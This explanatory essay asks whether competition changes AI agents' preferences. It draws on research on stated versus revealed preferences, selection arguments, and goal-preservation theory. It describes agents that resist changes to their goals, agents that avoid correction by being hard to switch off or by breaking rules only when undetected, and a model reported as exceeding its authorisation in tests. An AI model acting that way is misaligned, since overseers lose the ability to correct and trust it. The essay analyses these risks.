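# Do competition and social interaction change what AI agents prefer?

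## What it means for an AI agent's preferences to change

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions over many steps, such as searching, running code, sending messages and placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now use these agents to sell, bargain and compete for users in settings with both people and other agents. An agent can come under pressure there because a rival may undercut it, customers may favour a certain manner of speaking, and other agents may persuade it to change its position. The question is whether such pressure changes what an agent prefers, or only how it acts on preferences that stay the same.

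Economists have long argued about whether people's preferences change. They usually assume that preferences come from outside the market and stay fixed while prices and incentives change. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed the evidence against that assumption, though by his own account little of it would convince a confirmed sceptic. He pointed out that an institution may change what people do by changing only their incentives, or it may change their preferences. Both can produce the same behaviour, which is also why it is mostly difficult to tell whether an AI agent's preferences have changed.

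### Preferences, choices and statements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes humans (and perhaps higher animals), whose preferences are states of mind, from machines, plants and institutions, which may still choose in an orderly way. For machines, we can speak only of preferences reconstructed from choices, but that is enough to ask whether competition and social interaction change them. An agent's *effective preference* is the ranking of outcomes that best predicts its choices across situations, whatever goes on inside it. Identifying that ranking requires more than one situation because a single choice fits many rankings. An agent that books the morning flight may prefer mornings, or it may have found a cheaper seat.

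In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) reconstructed preferences in this way for 20 language models. They had each model choose between two tasks and then do the one it chose. In one experiment, models chose between a batch of items and a batch twice as long. They generally took the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Such questions rated about 310 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a model would pick the otherwise similar alternative about six times in seven. More capable models also made fewer circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) among questions. The same trend appeared for occupational tasks, but it largely disappeared when the researchers excluded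 models that strongly favored options in a particular position. Still, the choices are consistent enough that it makes sense to talk about a model's preferences changing.

A *stated value* is what an agent says it favours when asked, for example in a questionnaire. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. Wang and colleagues object that it tested "revealed" preferences with hypothetical cases, such as a runaway trolley, so the model's answers had no consequences for the model.

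In three studies, what models said about themselves at best partly matched what they did. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values, then thousands of multiple-choice questions built from real requests for advice on Reddit, with each option standing for one of the values. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average. People showed a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.41 among 47 who took the questionnaire and answered a sample of the scenarios. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the problem was that questionnaires written for humans suit models badly. He used a questionnaire about habits peculiar to language models, such as needless refusals, and compared the answers with 151 people's ratings of samples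 of the models' behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though wordiness was a partial exception. In *AgentHabit* (2026), fourteen models' descriptions of how they typically behave on everyday tasks also only partly matched what they did.

One explanation is that a model's account of itself draws on a general picture of AI assistants. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this with experiments in which other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (correlations of 0.35 and 0.24). If that is right, a model's questionnaire answers may change after a heated exchange while its choices stay the same, or its choices may change while its answers stay the same. Researchers call either change from an agent's starting point *drift*, so a report of drift means little unless the reader knows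 whether the answers or the choices changed.

The answers a model is allowed to give also affect the results. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how well stated and revealed rankings agreed in 24 models while varying the permitted answers. When models could reply "depends" or "equal preference" to abstract questions about values but still had to choose in concrete dilemmas, the rank correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could give the same replies in the dilemmas too, many of their correlations fell to zero or below, because few decisive choices remained to rank. So part of the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from forcing models to choose when they have no firm ranking, and a before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if the questions are asked in the same way both times. Mahajan and colleagues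 also added each model's own stated ranking to its instructions, but this did not reliably bring its choices into line and often made the match worse.

### Why a trained agent need not want its reward

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that the reward tends to rise. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, which is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. A policy can be learned or fixed.

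It is tempting to conclude that a trained agent wants reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes the inference for a common family of training methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards it collects. In the simplest of them, the adjustment after taking action *a* in situation *s* is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, α for a small step size and R for the reward that followed. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely, and R scales the size of the move. The rule does not require the policy to represent R, let alone desire it.

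Turner describes a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about trash and bins. If the machine later figures out what the button does, that knowledge alone doesn't give it a reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. He compares this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

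Turner allows that training could make an agent want reward, though he considers this one of many possible results, and he expects agents to have some weaker values around reward. He also says that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model, and such a model may well have already been trained on text about reward. The writer Gwern disagrees more broadly. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* records his view that a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim for reward. The obvious candidates are programs that choose moves by searching ahead for the highest score. Even so, knowing an agent's reward is not enough to establish its effective preference. The tedium result is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues point out that training often rewards language models for dull work, yet the models still choose less of it. The researchers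 could not say where the aversion came from, because they had no access to the models as they stood before that training.

A company that rewards an agent for each sale gets a policy that sells. The agent's choices may fit a preference for closing sales, pleasing customers or sounding confident. These preferences can produce the same choices in the shop, but they lead to different choices in other settings.

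### Four routes by which a change can come about

An agent's behaviour changes fastest through text in the current conversation. A language model's next action depends on this text, so a customer's plea or a rival's threat can alter it within seconds. The model's weights stay the same, and a new conversation starts without the effect.

Many agents write notes to a file or database, and the surrounding software feeds these into later conversations. This does not change the model's weights, but the notes keep influencing the agent until someone deletes them, and they can also influence other agents that read from the same store.

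Further training changes the model's weights, so its effects persist across every conversation. To undo them, an operator must train the model again or restore an older copy.

*Selection* is usually the slowest kind of change. It changes a population, without changing any individual, because some variants are kept or copied more than others. Selection depends on *material payoff*, which is whatever determines whether an agent or its type survives and multiplies, such as profit. Material payoff is distinct from the agent's own preferences and may also differ from its training reward.

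### An example, and two tests

Researchers have run sales experiments with real models, but invented numbers make the possibilities easier to distinguish. Suppose an honest sales agent closes 50 of every 100 sales it attempts, and one that exaggerates closes 56.

In case one, an honest agent starts to exaggerate when a rival is present and goes back to plain description when the rival leaves. Its tactics change, but its preferences may stay the same, because a single ranking, such as "be honest unless honesty will lose the customer to somebody else", covers both behaviours and could have been in place from the start.

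In the second case, the agent has spent a long time among rivals and now exaggerates even when none are present. Its old ranking no longer predicts what it does, so its effective preference has changed.

In case three, the operator runs one honest agent and one exaggerating agent, compares their sales and retires the honest one. Customers now meet only the exaggerating agent, so the population has changed even though neither agent has. The operator may not have good grounds for the choice, because two agents of identical ability would differ by six or more sales in a hundred about four times in ten by chance. Selection can also happen without retiring an agent. If the operator starts with the customers split equally and each month divides them in proportion to the previous month's sales, the exaggerating agent's share grows from half to about 80 percent in a year.

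Bowles requires that a preference persist over time and explain behaviour outside the setting that produced it, which gives two tests for telling these cases apart. The first is whether the change remains once the pressure is gone, and the second is whether it appears in situations unlike the one that caused it. In case one, the exaggeration stops when the rival leaves. In case two it continues, and the second test requires a different kind of task. One might ask the sales agent to report its own errors to the operator, or to write a reference for a colleague, and see whether it exaggerates there too. If it exaggerates only to customers, the change is real but narrow. In case three, neither test detects a change in either agent, because each behaves as it always did, and what happened is visible only in a count of which agents remain in service.

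In people, changes of this kind can spread to seemingly unrelated attitudes. Bowles cites an experiment by Breer and Locke in which less than four hours of work on assigned tasks shifted people's attitudes on matters including family life. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter reports a human experiment in which something like cases one and two occurred together. Market competition encouraged opportunistic behaviour, and the market setting separately lowered participants' regard for others.

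The tests can mislead in two ways. First, an agent's beliefs may have changed rather than its values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's preferences can shift because her beliefs did, while her underlying values stay the same. An agent that has come to believe every customer is secretly comparing offers will exaggerate even when no rival is apparent, so it will look like case two. If belief was the cause, good evidence that no rival exists should make the agent honest again. Second, the result can depend on what counts as the agent. Suppose the exaggeration persists after the rival has gone but stops when someone deletes the agent's notes. The effective preference of the model together with its notes has changed, but that of the model alone has not. A study should make clear which of these claims it supports.

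### Games and moving targets

Much of the research on interacting agents uses a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect, and they receive these payoffs (the first player's number comes first):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
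|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Each player then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

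Repeating the game can give even a wholly selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* of another, and that the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) in expectation, while defecting from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w), so cooperation does at least as well once *w* reaches one half. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore poor evidence of a cooperative preference. A single round with a stranger the agent will never meet again is a better test because it removes this incentive.

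In a real change of preference, by contrast, a player might come to value each point the other receives at a fraction *k* of a point of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating would then be worth 3 + 3*k* and defecting 5. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 5*k* and defecting 1 + *k*. Once *k* exceeds two thirds, cooperating is better in both cases, even in a single round, although the material payoffs in the table have not changed.

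Learning adds a further complication when the other party also learns. An agent training alone in a fixed environment can try an action many times and get a steady estimate of what it earns. With another learner present, that estimate keeps shifting, because the value of each action depends on a policy that is itself changing. For example, if an agent's partner currently cooperates nine times in ten, defecting earns the agent 4.6 a round on average and cooperating earns 2.7, so training pushes the agent towards defection. The partner now meets mostly defection, and its training pushes it towards defection too. Each adjustment raised the learner's reward against the partner it faced at that moment, yet both end up earning 1 a round. This is *naive multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which each agent is trained to raise its own reward as if the others were a fixed part of the environment.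 The agents' policies have changed, but the two tests are again needed to determine whether the agents have acquired a preference for defection or only a good response to one particular partner.

There are four competing views of how competition and social interaction affect AI agents' preferences. The first is that competition selects values, whatever designers intended, because people keep and copy the systems that win customers and resources. The second is that a capable agent has reason to protect its goals, so rivals and partners change its tactics but not its preferences. The third, more hopeful view is that interaction can favour cooperative preferences, because under some conditions agents that care how others fare end up with higher material payoffs than selfish ones. The fourth, which is about language models in particular, is that a social setting changes a model's persona, the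 character it takes on in a given context, but not its underlying dispositions.

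## The view that competition selects the values of AI systems

In the sales example, an operator retired the honest agent because the exaggerating one sold more. The operator could have done this without caring about exaggeration. People who think competition selects the values of AI systems expect the same thing to happen across a whole economy. They argue that systems differ, that people copy the ones that do well, and that some traits bring in more money, users or computing power than others. They expect those traits to spread, whatever the designers intended or the agents prefer.

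### The argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the fullest case for this view. Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection, none of which depends on genes. Individuals must vary in their traits, later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones (which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must spread at different rates.

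AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions. They vary because companies adapt agents to different jobs and give them different goals and limits. Retention is strongest when somebody copies a system, but developers who train a new model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time, and competitors imitate each other. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which built a browser on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome after Chrome drew users away from Internet Explorer. AI systems also spread at different rates, since customers clearly adopt some more than others.

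Meeting the conditions shows that some selection takes place, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours. To argue which traits it favours, Hendrycks relies mostly on the effect of constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it also has illegal options. Even if it rarely uses them, it gains an advantage over the first when breaking the law would help and nobody would notice. Hendrycks expects similar advantages for agents that only appear useful, and for agents so entangled in a company's operations that they are inconvenient to switch off, since a company is more likely to stop using an agent that is easy to switch off.

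He calls the traits that win in this way selfish, in a technical sense borrowed from biology. Selfish behaviour increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless often counts, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. With a definition this wide, the claim that selection favours selfish AIs is partly true by definition, because whatever spreads must have propagated well. The further claim that the traits that spread will do so at people's expense needs evidence. Its main support is the argument about constraints, which is incomplete because extra options can be a handicap. If customers know that an agent will keep its word, for example, it can make bargains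 that are unavailable to an agent free to break its word.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Developers later gave up much of that transparency by moving to neural networks that learn for themselves, which performed better and could do more. This is a fair example of developers giving up a safety property to gain a competitive advantage. It is weaker evidence that competition changes an AI system's values, because a chess program's goal is still to win at chess even if people can't inspect how it works.

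Another limit on selection is that it acts only on what affects material payoff so, like a reward for each sale, it favours equally all preferences that lead to the same sales. Competition can therefore shape how agents behave when money or users are at stake without consistently affecting their other choices.

### What the winners would value

The worry is older than language models. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied it to human minds copied onto computers. He supposed that some of these minds would hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because buying arithmetic or decision-making from a specialist would be cheaper than doing it themselves. Minds that insisted on doing their own thinking would lose ground. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interest in things like friendship and art *eudaemonic*. He fears that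 agents devoted only to their own spread would replace them, either by driving them to extinction or by leaving them with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because of what the eudaemonic agents could have done with the rest.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution runs this way by default. Like Turner, he points out that people mostly want things other than the spread of their genes (very few men donate to sperm banks at every opportunity), so preferences can lag behind selection for a long time. Human generations are slow, though, while anyone with the hardware can copy software in seconds.

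The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this but is not very alarmed by it. He expects our descendants, if they go on competing, to end up valuing reproduction directly and abstractly, after which their values need not change again. But life on Earth has competed for about four billion years without destroying everything of value, and he thinks moderate changes in our descendants' values are tolerable. He is more afraid of a single global authority, which could decay with no rival to replace it. He agrees with the pessimists that competition changes values in the long run, and disagrees with them mostly about how bad the outcome would be and how much harm preventing it would do.

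In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to isolate the hardest version of the problem by assuming that people can get AI systems to pursue the goals they choose. AIs then do all the work while people's values direct it, much as a parent's care for a child directs the security guard the parent hires. Even then, some values might lose to others.

This can happen through a race that nobody wants, such as an arms race in which every party would prefer smaller arsenals. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such races because everyone involved has a reason to agree to stop. He worries more about cases where an agent's values themselves put it at a disadvantage. His example is competition with "locusts", agents that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy gets an agent to the next one 1 percent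 faster. An agent that wants to use galaxies for something, even for making paperclips, would rather not burn them and would gladly agree with its rivals not to. Locusts would refuse because they want to burn them. If such cases are possible, good agents cannot always copy a winning strategy.

Carlsmith admits that this is slightly unfair, since he can pick the rival from all possible values, and the competitors that arise may not include locusts. The example also depends on the physics of space. One commenter on the talk gave about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value in expectation.

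Carlsmith's reply to a questioner is more relevant to today's agents. The questioner pointed out that real competitors will be only partly like locusts, but Carlsmith thinks selection would still push them in that direction. An agent that once valued money or influence as a means, and starts to value it for its own sake, may gain a small advantage, and small advantages can accumulate through selection. This would be a real change in the effective preferences found in a population. For example, a sales agent that values sales for their own sake will make bad sales that an agent that values them only for helping customers would pass up.

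### How fast a trait spreads, and what stops it

None of these writers needs the advantage to be large. Let *p* be the share of systems that carry a trait, and suppose that people copy carriers 1 + *s* times as often as other systems. Each round of copying then multiplies the odds of the trait, *p*/(1 − *p*), by 1 + *s*. Take a 5 percent advantage (*s* = 0.05) and a trait that starts in 1 percent of systems. Its odds begin at 1 to 99, so they must grow 99-fold before the trait reaches half the population, and the number of rounds this takes is

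n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

The trait stays below 10 percent, where it would be easy to miss, for about the first 49 of those rounds. The exaggerating sales agent, which sold 12 percent more than the honest one, would need only about 41 rounds in total.

How long this takes depends on how long a round lasts. If developers release new models twice a year, 94 rounds take 47 years. If an operator tries variations on an agent's instructions every day and keeps the ones that sell best, they take about three months. Hendrycks likewise says that the number of generations matters more than the time that passes.

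Now suppose that in each round, after the copying, developers find a fraction *m* of the carriers and retrain them so that they lose the trait. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, keeps the two effects apart:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w · Δz)/w̄

Here z is 1 for a system with the trait and 0 for one without it, so its average z̄ is just the share *p*. The number of copies a system leaves is w, with average w̄, and Δz is the difference between a copy and its original. The covariance term is selection, and it is positive when carriers leave more copies than others. The other term covers changes between original and copy, which is where correction comes in. For our trait the equation becomes

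Δp = [s · p(1 − p) − m(1 + s) · p] / (1 + s · p)

While the trait is rare, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the trait spreads only if *s* is greater than *m*(1 + *s*), which is the same as *m* being less than *s*/(1 + *s*). For a 5 percent advantage, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8 percent. If developers correct a larger share of carriers than that in each round, a rare trait cannot spread.

Correction below the threshold doesn't remove the trait, but it does limit how common it becomes:

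| Carriers corrected each round | Share of systems at which the trait settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 4% | 16% |
| 5% or more | 0% |

The table assumes that the advantage stays the same and that no new carriers appear, and both assumptions are doubtful. Carlsmith warns that there is no single scale of competitiveness: a shark beats a gorilla in the water but not on land. An advantage may also shrink as a trait becomes common. For example, once every seller exaggerates, customers stop believing any of them. New carriers, by contrast, help a trait persist. Bostrom observes that if eudaemonic agents sometimes lose their values, or have offspring without them, an equal number of other agents must gain those values to keep the eudaemonic share steady. That number must be larger if the trait also has a copying advantage. Suppose developers correct 10 percent of carriers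 each round, well above the threshold, but one in every thousand other systems picks up the trait by accident. The trait then settles at about 2 percent instead of disappearing.

### Objections and replies

The threshold helps weigh the common objections to the argument. Some amount to the claim that developers correct a lot, others that the advantage is small or negative, and one that there is hardly a population to select from.

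That developers choose what they build, whereas evolution is blind, is a weak objection on its own. Dog breeders also choose deliberately, and they have changed dogs enormously. A developer who picks the model that users like best is doing the selecting. The objection is stronger when it points out that developers can look for a harmful trait and train it away. The correction rate they need is low. Even a trait that doubled the rate of copying would fail to spread if developers corrected more than half of its carriers each round. A company that tests every model before release, and withholds the ones that fail, can stop far more than half.

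Much then depends on whether the tests can detect the trait. If a developer inspects 8 percent of its systems each round with a test that always works, a trait with a 5 percent advantage dies out. If the test misses half the carriers, the effective inspection rate is 4 percent and the trait settles at 16 percent of the population. Carriers that the test tends to miss will also outlast the ones it catches, so the test will catch a smaller share of carriers over time. Hendrycks has a related worry about training, which is that rewarding AI systems for saying what people believe to be true also rewards them for telling people what they want to hear.

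Only a few companies train the most capable models. If there are ten models in the world, a trait can't start in 1 percent of them and spread, and luck matters a great deal. In a standard mathematical model in which one variant at a time copies itself over another, a variant that starts as one of ten and has a 5 percent advantage takes over the whole population about 12 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it has no advantage. So selection among a handful of large models is weak unless the advantages are large, and a single company's decision can outweigh it. Hendrycks answers that users and companies customise models for their own purposes, which produces many more variants than there are models. I find that convincing for traits that come from instructions, notes and small amounts of extra training, but less convincing for traits that all copies of a model share.

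One objection is that bad behaviour can lose an agent business. If six of the exaggerating agent's 56 customers return what they bought, its advantage disappears, and if seven do, selection favours honesty. Someone in Carlsmith's audience argued more generally that companies compete to give people what they want, so competition may reward goodness. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, which is good for people only as long as people have the money. Hendrycks would add that penalties fall only on misconduct that somebody discovers. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught" will behave well only where it expects discovery. The objection is therefore strong for harms that customers notice, but weak for harms that they miss or that fall on somebody else.

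Coordination could settle the matter by getting every developer to correct its systems, but developers compete too. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one corrects 8 percent of carriers each round while the other corrects none. The 4 percent average doesn't matter, because the trait takes over the second developer's systems completely. Once it has, and assuming the 5 percent advantage carries over into sales, that developer's share grows from half to three quarters in about 23 rounds. Bostrom describes this as selection reappearing at a higher level. A power that restrains itself loses to powers that don't, so he concludes that in the long run only a *singleton* could control evolution. By this he means a world order with one independent decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance. Instead of banning everything dangerous,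 it could tax the agents that spread at others' expense and subsidise the others, which would lower the trait's advantage, *s*, rather than raise the correction rate, *m*.

Carlsmith agrees that the best futures probably require much constraint on competition, but he spends much of his talk on how badly this could go, from stagnation to totalitarianism. The choice is less stark for the nearer future. When an audience member remarked that liberal democracies already have targeted limits on competition, Carlsmith said that his view was not far from that. A law against deceptive selling that is enforced on every seller in a country changes the payoffs for all of them without requiring a world government. Bostrom's argument applies again when the sellers, or the developers behind them, compete across borders.

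### Three events

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people liked for its warm manner, is the clearest recent case of users acting as a selecting force. It had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, reports that some users had built their work around GPT-4o. Others disliked GPT-5's personality, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

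OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It also said that feedback from users who liked the model had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Selection by users thus kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months and spread some of its traits to its successors, even though OpenAI then retired it. Traits can be retained this way without anyone copying the system itself.

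Wu notes that OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o, so the developer was correcting a trait that some users rewarded. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign against GPT-4o's retirement showed the danger, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted losing it. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that systems will survive by making people reluctant to switch them off, though the model need not have wanted to survive for this to happen. OpenAI's announcement includes no measurement of whether the later models brought back the reliance along with the warmth.

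The 0.1 percent figure is also not a clean measure of how well GPT-4o competed. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese account of the campaign, reports the petitioners' reply that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users back to GPT-5. OpenAI chose the default model, and that choice probably affected usage more than any trait of the models did.

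The campaign has continued. By October 2026 a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and in July a coalition had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. ITHome reports no reply from the company. Developers can still reach some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the last day for the remaining dated versions of the main text model. Shortly before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described some users' efforts to build their own replacements. Publishing the weights would make this much easier. It would also end OpenAI's power to correct the model, since anyone could keep and copy the version they preferred.

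Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 concerned a developer's willingness to make corrections, not any particular model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competitive pressure weakened the constraints in this case without eliminating any developer. Bostrom had foreseen that powers that expect to lose by their restraint may give it up before any rival overtakes them, so the effects of selection can appear before any selection takes place. Anthropic did not abandon correction, and its new policy relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports.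 But it made the most expensive form of correction, a pause, depend on how far behind its rivals were, as one would expect from the reply about competing developers.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a release to remove this variant before customers could choose it, so the rate of correction for this trait in this model was 100 percent.

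The case supports the view that developers choose values deliberately, though it is an easier test of that view than it looks. The tests found the fault, but many customers would also have objected to it, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Safety and sales may therefore have favored the same decision. A harder test would be a trait that users like but the developer thinks is bad for them. Of the three events, GPT-4o comes closest to that. OpenAI gave in to its users within days, and it permanently retired the model only when most of them were already using its successors.

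## The view that capable agents keep their goals and change only their tactics

People who think that capable agents keep their goals mostly have in mind systems that can foresee a change to their goals and do something about it, unlike GPT-4o, whose values, if it had any, made no difference when OpenAI retired it. They argue that such an agent has good reason to protect what it values, and that it can meet competition by changing its methods instead.

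### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He calls goal protection a *drive*, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He starts from an agent that picks whichever action it expects to serve its goals best. Changing its goals is one possible action, but the agent judges that change by the goals it has now, and an agent with different goals will usually do less for them.

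Economists write an agent's goals as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If U is the agent's present utility function and U′ a proposed replacement, the agent keeps U whenever

E[U | keep U] > E[U | adopt U′]

where E stands for the expected value. U′ affects what the agent would do after the change, but the agent scores both futures with U. Suppose a sales agent wants customers to end up with products that suit them. It closes 50 sales a month, all of them suitable. If it wanted sales for their own sake it would close 56, of which 40 would be suitable. By the new goal the change is an improvement, from 50 to 56. By the goal the agent actually has, it is a fall from 50 to 40, so the agent refuses.

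On this account, competition can still change an agent's preferences in one way, by making them consistent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, notes that rivals can exploit an agent with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap. After three swaps it has the option it started with and three dollars less. Competitors give it a reason to remove the inconsistency, but not to adopt new goals.

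Omohundro also admits exceptions. Some are contrived, such as an agent whose only goal is that its utility function should have a certain content. Another is much more relevant to competition. Suppose a rival can steal something worth 4 from an agent. If the agent retaliated, it would lose another 1 and the rival would lose 6. An agent that cares only about its own resources won't retaliate, because that would add to its losses, and a rival that knows this will steal. But if the agent gives itself a preference for revenge and lets the rival see it, the rival expects to gain 4 and lose 6, so it doesn't steal. By the standard of its original goal, the agent is 4 better off for having changed it.

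Weakness can also lead an agent to accept changes to its goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start valuing a marketer's products, and that a defeated system would rather have its goals partly rewritten than be destroyed.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent can sometimes do better by changing its goals than by pretending to, because pretending fails when others can see at least part of what it values and treat it accordingly. They expect an agent far more powerful than its neighbours to keep its goals, and one with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes. Where many comparable agents compete so fiercely that a small disadvantage is fatal, they think agents might give up nearly all their original goals and converge on almost the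 same utility function.

So the reasoning that usually favours keeping a goal can favour dropping it when competition is most intense. This depends heavily on whether others can see the goal. Today, customers and rivals usually have no access to the weights of another company's model, and would struggle to find a goal in them anyway. Current agents therefore have little to gain from sincerely changing a goal beyond what they could gain by acting as if they had changed it.

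### Copying a winning strategy

An agent that keeps its goals must still survive competition. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) stated a premise under which it could. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in noughts and crosses has no winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, because an extra move never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

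Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered competition between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. He offered this as an assumption for an argument, not as an established fact. If it holds for agents in general, no goal has an advantage over another. In the notation used earlier for the spread of a trait, *s* is zero for every goal, so selection does not change how common each goal is.

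The assumption is plausible up to a point because plans for very different goals often start with the same steps. Omohundro's chess-playing robot wants money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and a robot that wanted to cure a disease would also want money. But some agents want to use their resources along the way. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and earn the same rate of return, but one spends 5 percent of its total each round on things it values while the other reinvests everything. After 14 rounds, the first has less than half as much as the second.

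An agent that foresees this can save resources now and use them for its goal later, which works if the competition eventually ends. If the competition never ends, the agent keeps reinvesting and behaves exactly like one that values growth for its own sake. The two would differ only if the competition stopped, so keeping the original goal may do very little to advance it.

Copying a rival's tactics also fails when an agent cares about the means themselves. An agent that wants customers to be well served might exaggerate for a month to avoid being replaced and then serve them well, but an agent that values honesty cannot copy it without giving up some of what it values. Carlsmith's "locusts", which win by burning resources that others want to use, are an extreme case of the same problem.

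In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, so it may lose to an AI that pursues a goal as well as it can. Dai added that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind preferences like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" rather than orders to start a particular kind of company, so the strategy would be left to the AI. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, and suspected that he was relying on narrow ones to argue that such an AI is safe and on broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano answered that the narrow kind belonged to intermediate steps in training, and that the AI that people finally use would learn from a more capable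 system.

Christiano and Dai also agreed on some points. Christiano allowed that agents that care more about the distant future might gain a one-time advantage in influencing it, and Dai thought even that could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to a badly chosen AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In that case, they might have a strategy that preserves their values and fail to use it.

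### Whether values will decouple from competition

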